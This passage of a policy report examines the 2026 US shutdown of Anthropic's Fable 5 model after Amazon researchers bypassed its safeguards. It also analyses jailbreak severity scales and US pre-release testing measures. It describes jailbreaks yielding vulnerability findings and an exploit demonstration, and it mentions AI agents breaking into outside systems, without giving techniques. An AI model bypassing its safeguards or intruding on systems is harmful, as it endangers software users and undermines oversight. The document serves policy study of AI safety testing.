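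If officials believe that a dangerous tool is available to hundreds of millions of people, they can reasonably switch it off without a public consultation, but urgency only justifies delaying an explanation. Some of the evidence may be secret, but the House members offered to receive it in a classified meeting. A law could let the government suspend a model for a few days and then require written reasons, an independent technical check and a way to appeal.

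### How much the jailbreak revealed

With its safeguards bypassed, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for Amazon's researchers. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. On June 12, Anthropic said that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

Anthropic later published a fuller comparison. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration of the single exploit. The test also included Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Lutnick's order did not cover any of these models.

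Anthropic had made the kind of comparison that GAO left out of its tests and found no capability gain in the results Amazon had reported. An attacker who wanted only those results could have gotten them from a weaker model without a jailbreak.

Still, Anthropic ran the tests itself while trying to get its product back online, and the comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. A technique that produced modest results for Amazon might have produced better ones for someone who kept going, because Fable 5 is far more capable than Haiku 4.5 once its safeguards are bypassed. Officials may have had this possibility in mind when they maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, but the House members were still asking for the evidence on June 18.

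Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. In her view, the researchers had obtained the kind of ordinary help that defenders need from AI to keep up with attackers. Anthropic chose her, so her judgment carries less weight than that of an evaluator with no connection to either side, but it still carries some because few outsiders had seen the report.

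Moussouris also signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized it, and security leaders from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos were among the first to sign, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). By June 16 it had nearly 150 signatures. The signers argued that the jailbreak had only unlocked the ability to check code for security flaws, and that this should not count as an offensive ability. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*.

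Anthropic disagrees with part of that. It describes Mythos 5 as better at this work than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If so, officials had good reason to care about any weakness in Fable 5's protection. But defenders lost less from the shutdown than the letter suggests if the signers are right, because they could switch to another model. Amazon's specific findings are no more alarming in either case, since weaker models could reproduce them.

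The signers' argument about incentives was stronger. Defenders and attackers both begin by looking for flaws in software, so a model that helps one group will often help the other. The order prohibited no particular use, so Stamos overstated it when he told Axios in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research. But a developer that has seen a competitor lose its best product over a few vulnerabilities has a strong reason to make its own model refuse security research.

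### What officials asked Anthropic to do

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version on X the day after the shutdown. He wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. In Sacks's view, Anthropic prioritized keeping a consumer product online over safety, even though it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). White House officials likewise described the controls as a last resort.

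A person familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's initial position was that this was "not a real issue". Another said the government would never have acted if the company had started on a fix or paused access. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

These accounts may differ less than they seem to. Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was simple, that other models could do the same and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. The company may have meant this as an explanation, and officials may have taken it as a refusal. But the 90-minute deadline that afternoon left too little time for a repair. Anthropic had to train a new classifier to block the technique, and the public did not get the repaired model for more than two weeks. So the company could only withdraw Fable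 5 or defy the government.

Reports also differed over how good a repair had to be. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass. One official complained that Anthropic had released the model knowing it could be jailbroken. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* replies that everyone who works closely with these models knows they can all be jailbroken. It also points out that Amodei had weakened his own position in 2023 by saying that a jailbreak could one day be a matter of life or death.

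A person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic might only need to change its attitude so that everyone felt safe, a much lower standard than a model with no jailbreaks. The eventual settlement fell between the two and consisted of testing, repairs and reporting. If officials did once demand a model with no jailbreaks, they dropped that demand.

Some critics thought the jailbreak was a pretext for the order. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the administration had responded by labeling the company a supply chain risk and ordering federal agencies to stop using its products. Brown (2026) argues in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* that the order on Fable 5 looks like more payback. Sacks and a White House official denied any connection to the earlier dispute.

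The evidence for retaliation is circumstantial. The dispute over foreign access to Mythos gives officials a motive unrelated to the Pentagon, and Jassy's warning was real. But administration sources complained to Axios about Anthropic's manner and its use of a security expert they considered a "radical Democrat". Neither complaint is relevant to whether a model is safe. If Lutnick had given technical reasons in his letter, outsiders could have judged the order on those reasons without guessing at motives.

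Officials also complained that Anthropic had not honored the June 2 executive order on government vetting of advanced models. The company released Fable 5 before the government had set up the body that might have reviewed it. But participation was voluntary, and Anthropic says it received explicit approval to release the model. Vetting is no longer voluntary in practice if a company risks losing its product by releasing it before the government is ready to review it.

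### The terms of the settlement

The technical part of the settlement was the new classifier, which is claimed to block the reported technique over 99% of the time but also raises more false alarms for programmers. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so its praise for the safeguards, both before and after the repair, is awkward for the department. If Anthropic reported that praise accurately, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that Lutnick had treated as inadequate. The two judgments do not strictly conflict, since strong safeguards can still have a weakness.

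Anthropic also made commitments about future models:

- It will give government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign its own staff to help with the tests.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also pass on its reports about misuse before publishing them.
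- It will set up teams and set aside computing power for joint research with the government.
- It will work toward a shared, voluntary standard for all frontier developers.

Apart from those commitments, the company opened a program for researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 and is creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It also began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

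Together these promises cover much of what a legislator might put into a statute, but they are less binding. Anthropic sets no deadline for completing a repair, and its post describes no penalty for missing a commitment. The settlement does not commit other developers to anything. Some of the commitments continue earlier work, since Anthropic had already cooperated with the government on testing before release for nearly two years.

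Lutnick announced the end of the controls in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. He cited the export bureau's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The bureau could evaluate those risks differently after another jailbreak. For Commerce, changing its assessment of the models did not mean conceding that it lacked the authority to restrict them. Unless a court or Congress decides otherwise, it could send another letter imposing controls on Anthropic or a competitor.

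### Speed, proportion and competitors

The government can act quickly. The shutdown came about a day after Jassy's call, and that speed would have been good if the jailbreak had been helping someone attack a power grid.

But the government acted so quickly that there was little time to check the evidence. Fable 5 had been public for only two days when Jassy raised the matter, so Anthropic had very little time to examine Amazon's report. Running Amazon's examples on a few weaker models is fairly simple, and CAISI exists to do this kind of work. Officials could have asked for that comparison before ordering a worldwide restriction, or in the days after it. Instead, 18 days passed before the controls ended. A short suspension with a fast review would have given the public the same immediate protection with much less disruption.

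The order was also broad. Amazon's finding concerned software security, but people who used Fable 5 for translation or accounting lost it too. Anthropic's eventual fix shows that a narrower response was technically possible, since it diverts only risky requests to a weaker model. A cruder temporary filter on security questions might have been ready sooner. But export law gave Lutnick no obvious way to order one, because a license requirement governs who may receive a technology and has little to do with what they may ask it. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could at least publish technical thresholds in an existing holding category in its rules, so developers would know in advance which models concern it.

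An official told Axios that Anthropic was singled out because no other model had reached the standard set by Mythos, so none posed the same threat. Any future model that reached it would need to go through the administration. This rule could be defensible, since a jailbreak might release more when the model behind the safeguards is more capable. But the administration had not published a way to measure whether a model meets the standard. The rule also depends on what a model could do without safeguards, while the order responded to what one jailbreak had obtained. Judged by what that jailbreak obtained, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 were as dangerous as Fable 5, and both stayed available, although restricting Kimi would have achieved little because it is an open-weight model.

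The order also had some effect on competitors. On June 26 another developer, which had received no public order, announced that it would first release its new models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. It called this a short-term step while it helped the administration design a repeatable process. A person familiar with the matter had already described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

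The way the complaint reached the government also raises a concern about competition. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate, but Axios did not name the other companies that called. Anthropic was preparing to go public and competing with several firms that would gain from its absence. If a phone call to a cabinet secretary can take a competitor's product off the market, some company will eventually make one in bad faith. Companies should be able to report dangerous jailbreaks without fear, but officials need to verify the reports before acting on them.

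Anthropic has called for a law to deal with such cases. In its June 12 statement, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On June 30 it added that the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers. The company would benefit from such a process, since the lack of one has just hurt it, and Sacks had earlier accused it of using fear to obtain regulations that suit it. But a company that wanted only to escape interference would not ask Congress to create a lasting power to stop its own products, as Anthropic is doing.

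Even if people agree that such a power should exist, they still have to decide who would exercise it. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) describes the choice as between companies with huge commercial incentives and governments that may decide in secret. Both problems arose in June, when Anthropic assessed the seriousness of a jailbreak in its own product and officials overruled that assessment without publishing their reasons. CAISI was the obvious candidate to settle the technical question, but the public knows its opinion of Fable 5's safeguards only because Anthropic reported it.

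## A common scale for how serious a jailbreak is

In June 2026, officials and Anthropic disagreed over whether one jailbreak was dangerous, and they had no shared way to measure the danger. After Fable 5 came back online in July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was preparing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 by how much it would help someone carry out a cyberattack. In the autumn, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released its own version.

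Both versions are meant to help people discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms and decide which to fix first. Legislators could also use such a scale in law, for example by requiring developers to report every jailbreak above a certain level to the government and leaving them to deal with the rest. That would spare officials many trivial reports, provided that competent evaluators would give the same jailbreak roughly the same score.

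### The four measures

The first measure is capability gain, which an evaluator judges against existing tools such as vulnerability scanners and public hacking software. The top score of 4 means the model produces expert-level work or speeds experts up considerably, with severe consequences if misused. Help scores lower if it is unreliable or useful only to novices. If a jailbroken model lists 50 possible flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to find those two.

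Breadth measures how many different targets, tasks or kinds of attack a jailbreak works on. A jailbreak that works on a single vulnerability scores 0. Breadth matters partly because most attacks take several steps, and a broad jailbreak is more likely to help with all of them.

The other two measures concern how soon a jailbreak could cause trouble. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

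Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different kinds of expertise, the first in hacking and the second in using language models. If a jailbreak took a skilled prompter many hours to operate but produced something a professional hacker would value, it would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization.

A technique gets the full score for discoverability if it is already public, and 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted researcher has kept it confidential. The score can therefore jump when a researcher publishes the technique, even though neither the technique nor the model has changed. This is a reasonable way to describe the danger, since more people can use a published technique. It is less suitable as a basis for legal duties, because developers would have their lightest obligations while the jailbreak was still secret, which is the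 best time to fix it.

### From four scores to one level

An evaluator adds up the four scores, and the total determines the level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. If each step meant a fourfold increase, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one.

The evaluator scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic defines severity by the abilities an attacker would not otherwise have, so a jailbreak that adds none creates no extra risk. Without this rule, a well-known trick for getting a chatbot to repeat textbook material could score points on the other three measures and outrank a more dangerous jailbreak.

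An evaluator can raise the level if the scores seem to underestimate the real risk, but cannot lower it. A single alarming result, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, could justify raising it even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. So could a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental ability of the model and will take a long time to fix, or several open jailbreaks that are much more dangerous in combination.

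A developer therefore can't lower a CJS-3 to a CJS-2 after seeing the total. But it can still be lenient when scoring the four measures, and that first judgment matters most. A zero for capability gain immediately decides the rating. A law that used the scale would also need to specify whether an evaluator may raise the rating of a jailbreak that scored zero.

### What the Frontier Model Forum changed

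The Forum's version, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, keeps Anthropic's four measures under slightly different names and scores each from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Capability gain and scope determine a jailbreak's severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery determine its likelihood. Severity and likelihood are then combined into a rating from low to critical.

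| Measure | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | The Forum's Version 1.0, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: nothing beyond existing tools. 4: expert-level work with severe consequences | 0: nothing beyond existing models and tools. 3: similar to the model with no safeguards |
| Breadth, or scope | 0: works on a single vulnerability | 0: works for one action or target. 3: works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
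| Ease of weaponization, or deployment | Higher when the model does more of the work | 0: needs a highly skilled person to steer it. 3: a novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Discoverability, or ease of discovery | 0: months of specialist work, or kept confidential. Full score: public | 0: needs heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure. 3: anyone can look it up |

Anthropic's draft gives capability gain a special role only when it is zero. Otherwise, capability gain is simply added to three other scores, so a public and easy jailbreak that helps a little could outscore a secret one that helps a lot. The Forum treats capability gain as the most important measure and uses it to set both a minimum and a maximum for the other scores. This should make it harder for a jailbreak to get a high rating just because it is easy to find.

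The Forum also warns that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that the developer should handle it through its usual policies. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a model that helps someone knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Attackers can already buy this service on the black market, so the jailbreak adds nothing unless the model does it better. But Anthropic puts such attacks among the uses that Fable 5 should always block, so a jailbreak could get past one of the company's strictest prohibitions and still score zero.

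Version 1.0 is open for comment until December 21, 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum also plans to test it on different jailbreaks. A legislature that wrote the current text into law would be adopting rules that the Forum itself considers unfinished. If the law instead referred to the latest version, the Forum, an industry body, could change companies' legal duties by revising the scale.

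### The same result at two dates

Anthropic illustrates its scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and the company imagines someone jailbreaking an AI model at different times to find it.

Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it then would have given an attacker something new and very valuable. A technique that found only this flaw would score 0 for breadth, but an evaluator could raise the severity level because the discovery was so important. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak with the same output would have a capability gain of zero, and the evaluator would stop at CJS-0.

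This result is sensible, because nobody would be safer if a developer rushed to stop its model from pointing out a flaw that free software can find. But Log4Shell is an easy case, because defenders caught up as well and can scan for the flaw and repair it. If attackers got better tools and defenders did not, a jailbreak that added nothing to those tools would also score zero, even though the danger had become widespread.

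### Scoring the Fable 5 jailbreak

By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak provided no capability gain and was CJS-0, because weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same exploit without a jailbreak.

Officials never published a score, but their claim that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities implies a very different one. If the technique gave a user most of the hacking ability of Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, the capability gain would score at or near the top of the scale. Amazon's researchers had found several vulnerabilities, so breadth would be above zero, and higher if the technique worked for other hacking tasks. Anthropic itself called the jailbreak simple, which suggests a fairly high score for ease of weaponization. Discoverability is harder to score, because the researchers needed only days to find the technique but reported it privately, and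 Anthropic's rule allows a zero when a trusted reporter keeps a jailbreak private. The total could plausibly have reached high or critical.

So the same jailbreak could be CJS-0 or close to CJS-4, depending on whether an evaluator scores what Amazon's researchers obtained or what a more determined attacker could have obtained.

The scale would have shown both sides what to test, though it would not have settled the dispute. The Forum's definition of a 3 compares the jailbroken model with the same model running without safeguards, so evaluators could have used Amazon's technique on a set of difficult hacking tasks and given the same tasks to Mythos 5. Similar results would have supported the officials, while much worse results from the jailbroken model would have supported Anthropic.

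Anthropic's main defense in June was that other models could do the same thing, and the scale it proposed in July makes that defense decisive. The rule may still be right, and the Forum has adopted something very similar, but Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar and could not confirm whether Anthropic helped to write the Forum's.

### The precedent in software security

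The Forum's framework is roughly modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which software companies have had for years and which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Hardware and software vendors created CVSS because security staff wanted a uniform way to compare flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need an equivalent because nobody will ever eliminate them, so organizations have to decide which to deal with first.

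In FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for CVSS version 4.0, the Base metrics describe qualities of a flaw that are constant over time and for all users. The Threat metrics describe things that change, such as whether attackers have begun to exploit the flaw, and the Environmental metrics describe a particular user's circumstances. Log4Shell has kept its original Base score of 10 even though every scanner can now find it. The CJS scale has no such constant part, because its total combines breadth with capability gain and discoverability, which both depend on the date.

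The CJS scale also has no equivalent of the Environmental metrics. This matters because the same jailbreak may be a nuisance in a simple chatbot but a disaster in an agent with access to a company's customer records. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that an incident's seriousness should depend on its consequences, such as unauthorized access to data, and not on the jailbreak technique alone. A developer can't know every system its customers have connected to a model, so it may be unable to judge an incident's seriousness by itself.

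The US government has found that a severity score alone is not enough to decide which software flaws must be fixed. In 2019 its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered federal agencies to fix internet-facing flaws by deadlines based on their CVSS scores. But attackers never use most high-scoring flaws, and they use some with modest scores. In 2021 the agency added a catalog of flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, which federal agencies had to fix regardless of score. A jailbreak law could include a similar rule. A developer that finds criminals using a jailbreak in real attacks should have to report it, even if the jailbreak's capability gain is low.

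### Developers as their own graders

The developer normally scores a jailbreak of its own model, and it has an interest in a low score. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, the nonprofit that ranked four models' safeguards in July. He reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that even his organization has uneven experiences with developers, who listen to its findings but contest the severity and do not guarantee that they will act. A common scale would give both sides the same terms for discussing severity, but the developer would still make the final decision.

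CVSS has not removed this conflict of interest. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes its readers as organizations that take in scores set by vendors. But an outsider can often get a copy of the software, reproduce the flaw and challenge the vendor's rating. A developer's rating of a jailbreak is much harder to challenge. The technique is usually confidential, and the Forum's top score for capability gain requires running the model without its safeguards, which only the developer can do. The developer may also have fixed the hosted model before anyone else tries to test it.

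A researcher who reports a jailbreak may hope for a larger reward or more publicity, and a competitor may want to cause trouble, so a law shouldn't simply accept their scores instead of the developer's. It could let developers make the first assessment and require them to record each of the four scores, the reasons for it and the other models they used for comparison. A government tester could then check a sample, along with any case in which the developer and the person who reported the jailbreak disagreed by more than one level. A zero for capability gain would deserve the most attention, because it removes the jailbreak from the scale.

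### A baseline that moves

Capability gain would be a flawed measure even if the evaluator were honest, because it depends on what other companies have released. Suppose developers release ten models over two years, and each one, when jailbroken, helps a hacker slightly more than anything already available. Every jailbreak would score low because the evaluator would compare it with the previous model. After two years, hackers could do far more than at the start, but no single finding would have triggered a report.

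The order of release would also matter. Jailbreaks of the first model to reach a new level of hacking ability would get high scores. If a competitor released an equally capable model six months later, jailbreaks of that model would get low scores, even if its safeguards were much worse.

Poorly protected models could also lower the scores of jailbreaks of other models. According to Tom's Hardware, the tools already available to attackers in the Forum's framework can include other language models with fewer safeguards. If an evaluator treats whatever an easily jailbroken Grok 4.5 can do as already available, then jailbreaking a better-protected model of similar ability adds nothing to what attackers can do. If the baseline shifts in this way, other companies have a reason to do less when one company's safeguards fail. In the worst case, every jailbreak would score zero because every company's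 safeguards had failed.

A rival scale treats widespread failure in the opposite way, giving a technique a higher score the more models it defeats. It comes from 0DIN, which pays researchers for reports of flaws in AI systems, and runs to 10 points. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases 25% of the score on the share of AI companies whose models the technique defeats, 15% on the share of models, and the rest on how many subjects the technique can unlock and the quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a technique scores 6.95 if it works on three of five companies' models, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with answers of 80% quality. A technique that defeated every model would get four points for that alone, which reflects how many companies would need to respond. But the formula doesn't compare the technique with existing tools, so a jailbreak could score well while revealing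 very little that was new.

A good argument for the moving baseline is that fixing a jailbreak can only take away help that attackers cannot get elsewhere, while each fix tends to block some legitimate requests. Anthropic uses the same comparison to decide what Fable 5 should refuse. It tries to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that no other widely available model can find, but is more willing to let it find those that many models can find. Anthropic reasons that defenders gain more than attackers from knowing about a flaw. This is persuasive for finding flaws, since defenders can use the same models to repair them, but much less so for malicious software, which is of little use to defenders. Anthropic blocks requests for malicious software whatever other models can do.

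The moving baseline therefore works for deciding whether to fix a particular jailbreak, but it doesn't show whether chatbots as a group are becoming more dangerous. To measure that, governments need a baseline that doesn't change, like the one UK AISI used in biology when it compared people using frontier models with people who had only the internet. Repeating that comparison every year, with hacking tasks as well, would show the gradual increase that individual CJS scores miss. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes another approach, a benchmark that measures how well a whole AI system resists jailbreaks instead of grading one finding at a time.

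### Chemical and biological weapons

Both scales cover only cyberattacks, so neither can be used to rate the bombing plans that GAO's investigators obtained, or a jailbreak that produced instructions for growing a dangerous virus. A law that relied on either scale would leave out the subjects where a single successful jailbreak might kill the most people.

Other measurements exist for those subjects. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for example, estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get past a model's safeguards. Its results for help with chemical weapons include 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are useful for comparing products, but they don't measure how much the answer from a successful jailbreak would help an attacker.

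Adding chemistry and biology to the CJS scale would take more than new examples. Anthropic gives its highest scores for capability gain to jailbreaks that help experts, which makes sense for hacking because skilled attackers do the most damage. In biology, one of the main fears is that a model will help untrained people do what only specialists could do before, so a jailbreak that is useless to a virologist could still be the most dangerous kind. Comparison with other models is also harder, because testing whether instructions for a pathogen work may require a laboratory.

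*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have the government write a broader scale. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI models within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems, and each would come with required safeguards. The proposal bases this approach on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels.

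A law could use both such a scale, which would grade the model, and CJS, which grades the jailbreak. A model's hazard level could stay the same even if a competitor had released something equally dangerous. The law could require a report of any significant bypass of a model in the top level, even if the developer gave the bypass a low CJS score. But six months is very little time for several agencies to agree on such levels, and they would have to keep revising them as models improved.

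## Testing before release: from the 2023 executive order to the 2026 voluntary scheme

A severity score is only useful once somebody has found a jailbreak. Testing a model before release is meant to find jailbreaks earlier, while the developer can still strengthen the safeguards and the public can't yet use the model. The US government has pursued such testing since 2023, mostly through executive orders, which a president can issue without Congress and a successor can cancel.

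### The duty to report, 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It covered companies training AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. These companies had to tell the government how they protected their models from theft, who possessed the weights and how the models performed in red-team tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for the tests, and until then companies had to report any results on certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or with finding and exploiting software flaws.

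A president needs a statute to impose such duties on private companies, and Biden relied on the Defense Production Act. That 1950 law lets the government direct industry and collect information from companies for national defense. Critics objected that Congress had never meant it for chatbots. The Act was a stronger basis for requiring information than for blocking a release, and Biden's order set no minimum test score, so a company could report terrible results and still release the model.

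Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, so the duty lasted less than 15 months. Some developers voluntarily continued to give government testers early access.

### The order of June 2, 2026

Seventeen months later, Trump signed his own order. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls the logic of the two policies "structurally identical", since both are based on the idea that the government should see powerful models before the public does.

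A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted a 14-day limit, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump postponed a signing ceremony, then less than two weeks later signed a version with a 30-day limit, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026).

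The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with officials. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory license or permit for new models.

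The 30 days of access end when the developer plans to share the model with selected partners, although Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes them as access before publication. Partners may get the model long before the public does. Anthropic's first Mythos model went to partner companies and not to the public. Testers may therefore finish their work before the developer has built the safeguards for a public version.

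The benchmark also measures what a model can do, not how hard its safeguards are to bypass. The order does not mention jailbreaks or red-teaming, and a model could go through the whole process without anyone trying to jailbreak it. The definition does not cover a model that is excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking.

Another part of the order sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where agencies and companies find and confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. Anthropic's commitments after the Fable 5 dispute included taking part. The clearinghouse can help patch a flaw that an AI model finds in a hospital's software, but it has no comparable task for flaws in the model's own safeguards.

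Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework, so it was not due until August. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after Trump signed the order, and three days later the Commerce Department imposed an export license requirement. The order's ban on compulsory licensing did not prevent this, because it limits only the powers that the order's testing provisions create, and Commerce acted under a different law.

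The framework was still confidential in September, when a group of policy advocates asked Trump to publish it. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), supports the aim of safe innovation but asks the government to develop its review process in the open. The good reasons for keeping a benchmark of hacking ability secret, that a developer could train for it and an attacker could learn from it, do not apply to the rules on who may take part, how long a review lasts and what officials may do with the results.

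### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (also known as SpaceXAI) signed a two-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An independent outside evaluator would also check the controls, and a committee of the company's board would receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

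The accord is more demanding than Biden's order in that it calls for an outside evaluator and the repair of problems. But the results go to the company's own board, rather than to the government as they did under Biden's order. Business Standard notes that the accord also has no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, but until they agree, two evaluators could test Claude and Grok in completely different ways and both declare the controls sound.

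The accord created no new legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord does say that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

### The bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already proposed the most direct version of compulsory testing in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which they introduced in the Senate in September 2025. Under the bill, developers of models above the 10²⁶ threshold would have to take part in an Energy Department testing program, with red teams whose techniques "match or exceed" the jailbreaks that real attackers are likely to use. Nobody could release such a model without taking part, and the penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

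The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, leaves more of the testing to developers. A large developer would have to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish the results of its assessments by the time it releases a model. An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed the plan. The very largest developers would also have to hire a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge at least every six months whether their protection was adequate. Representative Scott Peters, who supports the bill, said in a statement from Obernolte's office that it would replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform standards.

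Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. It would require developers to test their models, disclose the findings and undergo regular evaluation by independent organizations registered with the Commerce Department. Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher who doubted the legality of the Fable 5 order, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

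In September, a group of senators was considering another approach, a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Deccan Chronicle, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also let the government block releases and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A developer would presumably offer its red-team results as proof, so a duty of care could make testing necessary even if the law didn't explicitly require it.

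Other members of Congress have proposed a lighter federal role. In February 2026, Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell introduced S. 3952, a bill on voluntary standards and evaluation tools. In October, Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for AI regulation that included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

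None of these proposals had become law by mid-October 2026. The FRONTIER Act was waiting in two House committees in early September, according to LegiScan. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill that month, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". But House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before the midterm elections, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

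### What a compulsory rule has to settle

"Red-team every model before release" sounds like a clear instruction, but the existing measures and proposals differ on nearly every detail.

| Measure | Who tests | What the developer must do | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023–2025 | The developer | Report red-team results to the government | No set consequence |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | The government | Nothing, since access is voluntary | No power to block release |
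| White House accord, September 2026 | The developer and an outside evaluator | Nothing enforceable | The company has promised to fix problems |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | Take part before release | A report on the risks, but no pass mark |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, checked by outside auditors and verifiers | Publish a plan, follow it and publish results | The verifier recommends corrections |
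| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer and registered evaluators | Test, disclose findings and admit evaluators | A judge can suspend the model if the danger is extreme and imminent |

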